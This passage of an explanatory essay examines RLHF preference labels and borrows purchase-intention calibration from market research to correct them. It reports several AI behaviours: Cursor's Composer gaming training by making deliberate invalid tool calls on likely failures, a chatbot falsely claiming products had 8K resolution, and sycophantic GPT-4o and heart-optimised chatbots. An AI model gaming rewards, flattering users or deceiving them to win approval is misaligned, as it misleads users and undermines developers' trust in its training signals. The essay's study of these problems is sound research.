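# Correcting human preference labels for reward models with methods from purchase-intention research

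## What a preference label records and why purchase surveys are relevant

A reward model is a program that scores an AI response to estimate how good people would judge it to be. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it to train chatbots and other language models, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the judgements are pairwise labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person picked as better. Market researchers have been asking people what they like and what they plan to buy for much longer. They have repeatedly found that the answers differ from what the same people later do, and they have developed corrections for this. It is still mostly untested whether those corrections can also repair the labels that AI developers collect.

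### From two responses to a score

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual three stages of RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. Then they collect comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model further so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

Nathan Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Response A mentions Rayleigh scattering and the shorter wavelengths of blue light. Response B attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks A.

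To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores would produce picks, and the standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. Give each response a positive strength p, and suppose that the chance of a judge preferring A is p_A / (p_A + p_B). A neural network more naturally produces numbers that can be negative, so write each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) then gives

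P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that A is chosen is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as A's score rises further above B's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change it.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer on the end that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible under the formula, which comes to the same thing as making the following loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

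loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose that partway through training the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that an annotator picks A. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training narrows the gap with a push more than twice as strong. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

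If 100 annotators compare the same pair and 69 pick A, the best-fitting gap is log(69/31), which is again 0.80. If 90 pick A, the gap is 2.20. A single label doesn't record how much better A is, so the size of the gap comes entirely from how often annotators agree. Most pairs get only a few labels, so the model has to pool that agreement across similar pairs.

In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so the quantity they try to raise is

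average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence is a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, of how far the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the price of straying. This is the stage at which a faulty label does its harm. If annotators have been rewarding length, the reward model learns to score length, and further training turns out a wordier chatbot.

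### Where human labels still matter in 2026

Much training no longer uses human comparisons. Developers can check a mathematical answer against the correct one or run a program against its tests. They can also build preference pairs automatically. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a prompt for a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g, where a response that follows the rule is preferred to one that doesn't. AI models now do much of the judging that people used to do. Human data is expensive, with a fairly small contract costing about $500,000, and many teams new to RLHF don't use any.

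Human preference labels are still used for work that cannot be checked automatically. Lambert's examples in *Lecture 8* are judging which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Large developers still pay for such judgements. Anthropic says in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family, as did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* in November 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user interactions, synthetic data and material made by experienced professionals. It does not mention preference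 labels, but its category of data created by OpenAI and its vendors could include them.

Human labels are still in use, but Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

### The purchase-intention question

Market researchers measure purchase intentions with a survey question, which Morwitz (2012) gives in *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* as: "How likely are you to purchase product x in the next y months?" People answer on a five-point scale, where 5 means that they are certain to buy the product, 3 that they could go either way and 1 that they are certain not to. Firms use the answers to decide whether a new product has enough buyers to be worth launching. In a 1989 study by Jamieson and Bass, between 70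 and 90 per cent of market research clients said they regularly measured and used purchase intentions.

Answers to purchase-intention surveys are misleading if taken literally. Researchers have known this since at least 1959, when Namias compared people's plans to buy household durables with what they actually bought. Morwitz reviewed some sixty years of such work and found that intentions do predict sales, but imperfectly, and that many of the reasons are ordinary. Someone who honestly says they plan to replace their car within six months may then lose their job or have to pay for a major house repair. The new model may arrive late or get worse ratings than expected, or interest rates may rise. People with no plans to buy a car sometimes need one after an accident, but the evidence Morwitz cites indicates that buying without a plan is less likely than planning to buy and not doing so.

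That asymmetry matters more than the amount of error. If people erred equally in both directions, a firm could survey more of them and the errors would cancel out, but a larger sample doesn't remove an error that leans one way. Researchers' remedy was to keep asking the question but stop treating the answer as a forecast. Jamieson and Bass's paper compared methods for adjusting stated intentions. In the simplest kind of adjustment (with invented figures), 200 people out of 1,000 tick "definitely will buy", records from earlier products show that 40 per cent of such people bought, and the firm expects 80 sales from that group instead of 200. It is hard to tell how many firms are this careful. Morwitz takes managers' heavy use of stated intentions as a sign that they think the measure is a good proxy for what consumers will do.

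A pairwise label resembles a purchase intention in that both are stated preferences, and the answer has little consequence for the person giving it. The annotator gets paid whichever response wins and doesn't have to rely on that response afterwards. Both are also used to predict something else. A firm wants to predict sales. An AI developer might want to predict whether users come back, or whether they would still endorse the response after checking it. Either could serve as the criterion behaviour, the later action or considered judgement that the labels are supposed to predict. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the standard RLHF method as treating disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed underlying preference, but the same assumption failed for purchase intentions.

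### Three ways for a label to misstate value

A label can favor the worse response. Lambert lists several biases that cause this: sycophancy, where annotators choose a response that flatters or agrees with the user over a more truthful one; a preference for long answers and certain kinds of formatting; and a tendency to judge a response by its opening words. Annotators can also be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator may be consistent, and each label may record a real preference, but not the one the developer wanted. The effect on scores can be large. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators would choose A if they had time to check the facts, for a gap of +0.41. If half of those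 60 choose B because it is longer, the split becomes 30 to 70 and the fitted gap is −0.85. The reward model then scores the worse response higher, and by a wider margin than the better one should have had.

A label can also identify the preferred response correctly but misstate how strongly the annotator prefers it. Annotators often record this strength. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced those answers to a binary signal before training. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its developers added a margin to the loss, so that the reward scores for a pair rated 5 and 2 had to be further apart than those for a pair rated 4 and 3. According to Lambert, they dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

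When labels don't record a margin, agreement among annotators stands in for the strength of their preference, and it is a poor measure of strength. Suppose that 98 in 100 annotators prefer a response without a spelling mistake, because the mistake is easy to see and nobody likes it. Suppose also that only 60 in 100 prefer a response that warns of a dangerous drug interaction, because the other 40 don't notice the danger. The fitted gaps are 3.89 for the spelling and 0.41 for the warning, so the reward model treats the spelling as more than nine times as important. Economists would want to measure the difference in a common unit, such as willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up to have the better response.

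Some labels reflect no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a generic greeting, which annotators must rate even though hardly anyone has a view about it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and a scale with an even number of points makes the problem worse because it doesn't allow a tie.

If annotators with no preference chose at random, the damage would be modest. About half would pick each response, and the reward model would correctly fit a gap of zero between the two. But if they fall back on a cue, such as which response came first, the model fits a gap where no preference exists. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency in two datasets is "systematic and directionally biased". Even random choices make other annotators' preferences harder to identify. If 50 annotators firmly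 prefer A and another 50 choose at random, about 75 of the 100 labels favour A. The dataset would look the same if all 100 mildly preferred A and each would choose it three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on that kind of weak preference, but they would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, the labels from annotators who have no preference.

### Where the analogy is weak

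A shopper can decline to buy, but an annotator comparing two responses usually can't reject both. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Pairwise labels therefore have no direct counterpart to a conversion rate, the share of people giving a certain answer who later act on it, because a purchase decision concerns a single product and a pairwise label records only how two responses compare. Offering a tie option, as the public comparison site Arena does, is of limited help because a tie doesn't show whether both answers are excellent or useless. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response is closer to the purchase question.

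The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so if annotators are too generous to every response by the same amount, the error cancels. In a purchase survey, a forecaster would have to remove that error. If annotators instead exaggerate every gap by the same factor, a developer might correct for it by halving all the scores, but no response would change rank. In the last stage of training, halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, which the developer could have done without any survey research. A correction borrowed from marketing is therefore useful only where the distortion differs between kinds of response, for example if it is larger for long answers than for short ones, or for flattery than for criticism.

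A buyer answers a purchase survey for their own household, but a paid annotator often judges on behalf of strangers, under pages of instructions about what should count as helpful, truthful or harmless. Lambert lists as open questions whether annotators follow those instructions or their own values, and whether labels given in a workplace transfer to end users. A market researcher can compare a shopper's answers with what the shopper later does. The same comparison makes little sense for an annotator who will never use the response, so the behaviour has to come from somebody else. Users who choose between two answers in the course of their own work suit this method better, and some chatbot companies collect such choices.

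The causes of error also differ. Many people don't follow through on a purchase intention because of something that happens after the survey, like the lost job. Annotators more often miss something that was already there when they chose, such as a false claim in a fluent paragraph. More time or better information might prevent that mistake, making statistical correction unnecessary.

### What has been published

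Purchase-intention calibration predicts behaviour from stated answers, using cases where both are known. A brief search found no published work that applies it to reward-model data, so doing this is, for now, a proposal by analogy. Several papers are close to this idea in different ways.

The closest study is *RLHS* (2025). Participants in its user study consulted an AI model, decided whether to buy a product, and rated their immediate satisfaction. The researchers then measured how satisfaction changed once participants learned the outcome. They compared two versions of Llama-3-8b, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given with partial hindsight. The version trained on immediate feedback got marginally higher immediate satisfaction, as one would expect if it had learned to produce good first impressions. On tasks outside the training domain, the hindsight approach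 beat it on every metric. This is good evidence that it matters when people are asked. However, *RLHS* collects feedback later, or simulates doing so, and does not estimate a conversion from early answers to late ones. The user study also used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

Another approach is to change how annotators judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports randomized experiments that either showed people extra information while they compared two stretches of behaviour or trained them beforehand to judge by a particular criterion. The aim was to bring the labels closer to what the learning algorithm assumes about them. This approach can improve the collection of new labels, but it doesn't change existing ones.

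*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses "calibration" in a different sense from purchase-intention research. Its method treats each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on some feature, such as length. It estimates the bias from the average score of responses of similar length and subtracts it. The corrected rankings agreed better with human preferences and with GPT-4's evaluations, and the gain was greatest for the most biased reward models. The method uses no behavioural data, so it relies on its assumptions to separate a bias towards length from the real merits of a longer answer.

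A market researcher who wanted to go further would first run into a shortage of data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the two responses and the label, and often a timestamp. They don't typically record what anyone did with the response afterwards. Without that record there is no calibration sample, the set of cases with both the stated answer and the later behaviour that every purchase-intention correction starts from.

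## Choosing the behaviour that the labels should predict

Forecasters correct purchase intentions to predict actual purchases, but preference labels have no equally obvious behaviour to predict. A developer therefore has to decide what to record before collecting a calibration sample, and the choice can change which of two responses counts as better. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that makes them lose money an hour later.

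A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so the developer also needs a behaviour they can trace to a particular response, or at least to a kind of response.

### Paying and coming back

A marketing researcher would naturally choose payment as the behaviour that the labels should predict. Because users must spend their own money, payment avoids hypothetical bias, the gap between the value people state when nothing depends on it and the value they show when they have to pay. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that people will decide to subscribe if ChatGPT genuinely helps them.

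A subscriber pays once a month or once a year for everything the chatbot does, so after several hundred conversations nobody can say which ones led to the renewal. People also renew because they forgot to cancel or because an employer pays, and they cancel because money is tight. A developer could serve two versions of a chatbot to thousands of people for some months and compare renewals, but that wouldn't show which of two answers to a tax question was better.

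Whether users return is quicker to observe. In the same post, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and that it cares less about time spent or clicks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, count a user as retained if they are active between 8 and 14 days after their first day, so measuring retention takes about two weeks. They warn that retention is hard to model because it is so distant from any single response.

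People also return out of habit or loneliness. MIT Media Lab reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes in a study of ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the experimental part, which followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may use chatbots more. Either way, a developer who treated heavy use as proof of benefit would have wrongly concluded that these participants benefited most.

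### How use and value come apart

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) is about online platforms, which infer what users want from what they do. It opens with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

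They model a user as two selves working through a stream of posts or videos. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to go on with probability q. Until it has had enough, it gets an average value v from each item, and every item costs it W, the value of doing something else instead. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, which happens with probability p. So when the thoughtful self is finished, the user still can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive one. On average,

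session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wanted. The second covers the overrun, which adds to the length and subtracts from the benefit. If the expected benefit is negative, the thoughtful self stays away.

With the invented values v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a user who faces no temptation (p = 0) consumes 5 items and gains 5 units of benefit. If the platform makes its content more tempting, so that p = 0.8, the session grows to 9 items and the benefit falls to 1 unit. At p = 5/6 the user consumes 10 items and gains nothing, and with any more temptation the user quits. If the platform instead kept p = 0 and made content that stays interesting for longer (q = 0.9), the user would also consume 10 items but would gain 10 units.

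Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content differs only in how tempting it is, the version with the longest sessions is the one that gives the user no benefit. If more tempting content is also more enjoyable, the benefit rises at first and then falls as temptation increases. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, but it can still fail them because it treats their behaviour as their preference.

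They propose using a second source of information. A platform can survey people after a session and check whether they report more benefit from longer sessions. It can also count how many people choose to visit, since in the model the thoughtful self makes that decision. This supports OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent.

But it only works if the thoughtful self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. That assumption fits temptation, because the guest knows the chips are a mistake, but it fits flattery poorly. Someone whose chatbot has praised a bad plan may think the advice over calmly, conclude that it was excellent and go back for more. Platformer describes a study that found roughly this. People whose conduct a chatbot had endorsed rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to consult it again.

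### Keeping or editing the output

A programmer who accepts a suggested change and keeps it has judged that change alone, during real work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its code-suggestion model on whether programmers accept the suggestions, a decision they make almost at once.

For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor uses feedback that comes a little later, usually within an hour of the agent suggesting an edit. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses to the live model into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

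Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Editing rates fell steeply until Jackson and colleagues changed the reward.

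Outside programming, keeping the output is weaker evidence. People may keep a paragraph because they haven't read it closely, and a writer who edits a draft heavily may have found it useless or inspiring. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a small number of people who sent AI-drafted messages to partners and relatives and then regretted it, some of them writing "It wasn't me". A measure that counts unedited drafts as successes would have included those messages.

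### Thumbs and hearts

A click on a reaction button takes seconds and applies to a single response, so it is the easiest behaviour to feed into a reward model. Meta has published the most detailed account of training on such clicks. Users of its chatbot leave a heart on about 0.1 per cent of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were plentiful enough at Meta's scale, plainly positive and correlated with retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7 per cent lower odds.

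They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to attract hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. They then used it to train the chatbot, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. One version of the chatbot gave the heart score no weight, a moderate version gave it 0.1 and an aggressive version 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent in the moderate version and by 28 per cent in the aggressive one, which had about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100.

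Much of the change was in tone. Responses became bubblier, with more exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent in the moderate version and 2.8 per cent in the aggressive one, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

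The link between hearts and retention doesn't justify using hearts as the measure, because people who give hearts may tend to stay only because they liked the product from the start. A chatbot trained to get more hearts may not keep more people, and the live test didn't settle this because it counted the same reaction that the chatbot had been trained to get.

Sharma and colleagues found a related problem with thumbs ratings in Anthropic's data. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by declaring a partner "toxic" or scripting a break-up message. In a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The share was well below the baseline when the transcript contained signs that the user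 had acted on such a script or judgement, often with regret. People choose whether to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if users approve of a reply before they experience its consequences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company used a signal of this kind to help train a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

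The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's account doesn't include a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much of the damage that signal caused.

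It is clearer why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use were good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the user results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

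Both behavioural measures favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days, and flattery had probably raised both. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But a longer-term measure helps only if users learn something in the meantime. Whether users come back the next day is already a longer-term measure than a click, and it failed too.

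### Outcomes and later judgements

Some tasks have a result that anyone can check, such as whether code runs or the tax office accepts a form. *RLHS* shows how a developer might score such a result. The researchers gave shoppers a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and hid the products' features so that the shoppers had to ask a chatbot about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable product cost $400, for example, a shopper who paid $500 for another suitable one would score 0.8.

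The researchers randomly assigned 200 participants, across ten such scenarios, to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback or the one trained with hindsight. Another language model, playing the customer, had supplied the training feedback for both chatbots. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return it.

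| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Satisfaction with the two chatbots differed by about a point, but only once users knew the outcome. *RLHS* found that first ratings correlated with the quality of the purchase for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but found no significant correlation for the one trained to win immediate approval. This is worse than ordinary noise in survey answers, because it suggests that training a chatbot to win immediate approval can make that approval uninformative.

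The proposed explanation is that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and what the chatbot says influences that prediction. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic. One model in the experiments did the latter by telling the customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. If the rater sees the outcome before rating, false optimism no longer raises the rating. The outcome can be simulated, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed.

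Hindsight works well when a user is shopping for a product with one required feature, because the user only has to check whether the product has it. In other tasks, luck can affect the outcome. A good job application may be rejected, and the applicant may then think less of the chatbot that helped to write it. Outcomes may also take months, and some requests, such as one for a bedtime story, have no outcome that would help in judging the response.

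In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied delayed judgement outside the laboratory. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happens, and again when they open an email that closely resembles the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them, while relevance ratings changed in 54 and fell in 36. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently emailing colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

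The direction of the change matches *RLHS*, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the five qualities tested, trust, changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), and all the ratings came from eight people. More than two thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework. One participant also told Gebreegziabher and colleagues that the repeated surveys had drawn attention to the chatbot's overly affirming manner, so asking twice may itself have lowered some ratings.

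### The charge of paternalism

Some people want the kind of chatbot that this evidence counts against. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) described a revolt against OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o for good. Only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, but Fortune estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. A developer who treats their approval as a distortion to correct is telling adults that they don't know what they like, even though they had months to compare GPT-4o with its successors.

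Sharma and colleagues have some sympathy with this. They accept that high ratings for disempowering conversations may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even with good intentions.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a cognitive bias influenced each label, and gives suspect labels less weight. The method assumes that people have true preferences underneath the ones they express. It was tested on questions for which researchers can identify an unbiased answer, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. Overruling that answer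 is easy to defend, but researchers have no correct answer to check against when the question is how warm a chatbot should be.

The usual reply is that any choice of target favours some preferences over others. A developer who trains on thumbs-up clicks favours what the user wants while reading, possibly over what the same user wants a week later. A developer who trains on renewals favours whoever pays for the subscription. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

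This reply correctly shows that a developer must choose, but some choices are still more presumptuous than others. In *RLHS*, participants revised their own ratings after learning a fact, whereas a developer who simply decides that warmth is bad for people overrules them. If people keep a preference when fully informed, a setting that lets them choose the chatbot's manner seems better than a correction, and OpenAI now offers one.

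Deferring to people's later judgement also has a limit, because some never find out that they were misled. Sharma and colleagues identified users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. In such cases a developer needs an outside standard, such as factual accuracy, and has to accept that applying it overrides what the user says.

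### A rule for choosing

The first step is to name the decision that the reward model will influence, such as whether a coding agent should attempt an edit or ask a question first, or how frankly a chatbot should disagree with someone's plans. The next is to choose the observable result closest to that decision, preferably one that can be attributed to a single response and arrives soon enough to collect in quantity. The last is to imagine a response that would do well on this measure without helping anyone, and to add a second measure on which it would do badly.

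For the coding agent, the main measure could be whether an edit is still in the code a week later. An agent could score well on that by attempting only easy edits, so the second measure should be the share of all requests that end in working code. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, the main measure could be the user's rating of the advice some days after acting on it. A flattering but wrong answer could still be rated highly if the user never discovers the mistake. A check of the factual claims by someone outside the conversation would be a better second measure than daily visits, which flattery also raises.

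Annotators' labels remain useful, whether a developer estimates one model from labels and behaviour together or keeps the labels as a second measure. Meta's experiment in effect used them as a second measure, because its helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Those scores fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version of the chatbot and by 16 per cent for the aggressive one. The aggressive version did better on hearts, but Han and colleagues judged that the moderate version had the healthier balance.

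## How far stated intentions and values depart from behaviour

Hardly anyone has measured how far preference labels for AI responses depart from the behaviour a developer wants them to predict. But researchers have measured two similar gaps many times, one between purchase intentions and purchases, and the other between what people say they would pay and what they offer when they have to pay.

Gaps of about a factor of two appear in research on both purchase intentions and hypothetical payments, but they have different causes. Months may pass between a stated intention and the purchase, so the intention gap reflects lost jobs and changed minds as well as careless answers. Payment experiments compare hypothetical and real offers for the same product, so the main difference is whether respondents have to pay. The gaps also differ in units, since the error is in the number of buyers for intention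 surveys and in an amount of money for hypothetical payment questions.

### Intentions and purchases

Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, use surveys that asked households about their plans and later asked what they had bought. In late 1988, 9.87 per cent of 2,000 households said they intended to buy a car within 12 months, and 5.01 per cent bought one. Personal computers, which were then fairly new, had a similar ratio. In January 1987, 22.6 per cent of 1,105 households intended to buy one within a year and 12.1 per cent did. (The text of the paper gives 15.3 and 5.7 per cent for the year, but its data table shows that those figures cover only months 7 to 12.)

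The totals don't show which households were wrong. Sun and Morwitz also break down purchases by stated intention, for the same computer sample and for 1,000 households asked about cars in late 1989.

| What the household said | Households | Bought within a year | Share that bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will buy a car within 12 months | 95 | 42 | 44% |
| Will not buy a car | 905 | 9 | 1% |
| Will buy a computer within 6 months | 82 | 59 | 72% |
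| Will buy a computer in months 7 to 12 | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| Will not buy a computer | 855 | 13 | 1.5% |

Of the 95 households that planned to buy a car, 53 didn't, while only 9 households bought one without planning to. These errors didn't cancel out, so counting each plan as a purchase gave 95 sales instead of the actual 51. The answers were still very informative, since households that planned to buy were about 44 times as likely to do so as households that didn't plan to.

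Researchers often summarise the link between intentions and behaviour as a correlation, which is 0 if intentions don't help predict who will act and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Sun and Morwitz cite a 1988 meta-analysis by Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw that found an average correlation of 0.53 across 87 behaviours. It varied widely between behaviours, with 95 per cent limits of 0.15 and 0.92. A later meta-analysis of durable goods found a correlation of 0.76. In the table, the correlation is 0.58 for cars and 0.61 for computers if the two groups of intending computer buyers are combined.

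A correlation can't show whether people overstate. If every shopper stated exactly twice their true chance of buying, the stated and true chances would correlate perfectly, but the sales forecast would still be double what it should be. The car survey had a large bias but an ordinary correlation, which a survey with no bias could also have.

Even biased intentions can improve a forecast. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) tested four intention-based forecasting methods on data for French and American car purchases and American wireless subscriptions. All four were more accurate than extrapolating past sales, and averaging their forecasts gave errors about a third smaller than extrapolation did. An earlier study of cars and houses found extrapolation more accurate, so intentions may not always help this much.

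### Buyers who had no plan to buy

In Sun and Morwitz's data, households with no intention of buying made 9 of the 51 car purchases and 13 of the 136 computer purchases. These shares are small for this literature. According to Armstrong and colleagues, in many studies most purchases come from people who had reported no plans to buy.

Most buyers can be people who had no plan to buy, even when intentions predict individual behaviour well, because people without a plan usually far outnumber those with one. Suppose (with invented figures) that 50 people in 1,000 plan to buy a product and 40 per cent of them do, which makes 20 buyers. If 4 per cent of the other 950 buy it, they add 38 more. People with a plan are ten times as likely to buy as people without one, yet almost two thirds of the buyers had no plan. The survey also understates sales, since 50 people said they would buy and 58 did.

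People may answer carefully that they have no plan to buy something and still buy it. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chocolate bar, which few people plan to buy in the next month although many realise that they probably will. Somebody with an old car may have no plan to replace it but know that it could break down. Asking people how likely they are to buy can identify these cases, which a question about intentions misses.

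### How intentions can be unbiased on average

Wright and MacRae (2007), in *Bias and variability in purchase intention scales*, concluded from two meta-analyses of published work that the scales are "empirically unbiased". They also found that the estimates varied much less than researchers had assumed. At first, this seems to conflict with surveys in which twice as many people intend to buy as actually do.

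One explanation is that the direction of the error changes from one survey to another. Armstrong and colleagues cite work showing that forecasts made directly from intentions may overstate or understate purchases. If one survey predicts that 20 per cent of people will buy and 10 per cent do, while another predicts 5 per cent and 15 per cent do, the average error is zero but each forecast is off by 10 percentage points. A firm launching one product still has to deal with the full error in its own forecast, because other firms' errors do not offset it.

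The form of the question can produce both kinds of error without anybody exaggerating. If 100 people each have a 60 per cent chance of buying a car, all of them can honestly say they expect to buy one, but only about 60 will. If another 100 people each have a 40 per cent chance, all of them can honestly say they don't expect to buy one, but about 40 will. Both forecasts would be right if people could state a probability, as on the 11-point scale that Juster introduced in 1966. This may partly explain why Wright and MacRae found that probability scales did even better than intention scales.

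Neither explanation removes the conflict entirely. If large errors in both directions were common, Wright and MacRae should have found high variability, but they found less than expected. Honest yes-or-no answers don't explain the car survey either. If households had said yes only when a purchase was more likely than not, and had judged their chances correctly, more than half of those who said yes should have bought, but only 44 per cent did. The safest reading is that overstatement is common but not universal, and that forecasters have to check the direction of the error for each product and question.

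### What widens the gap

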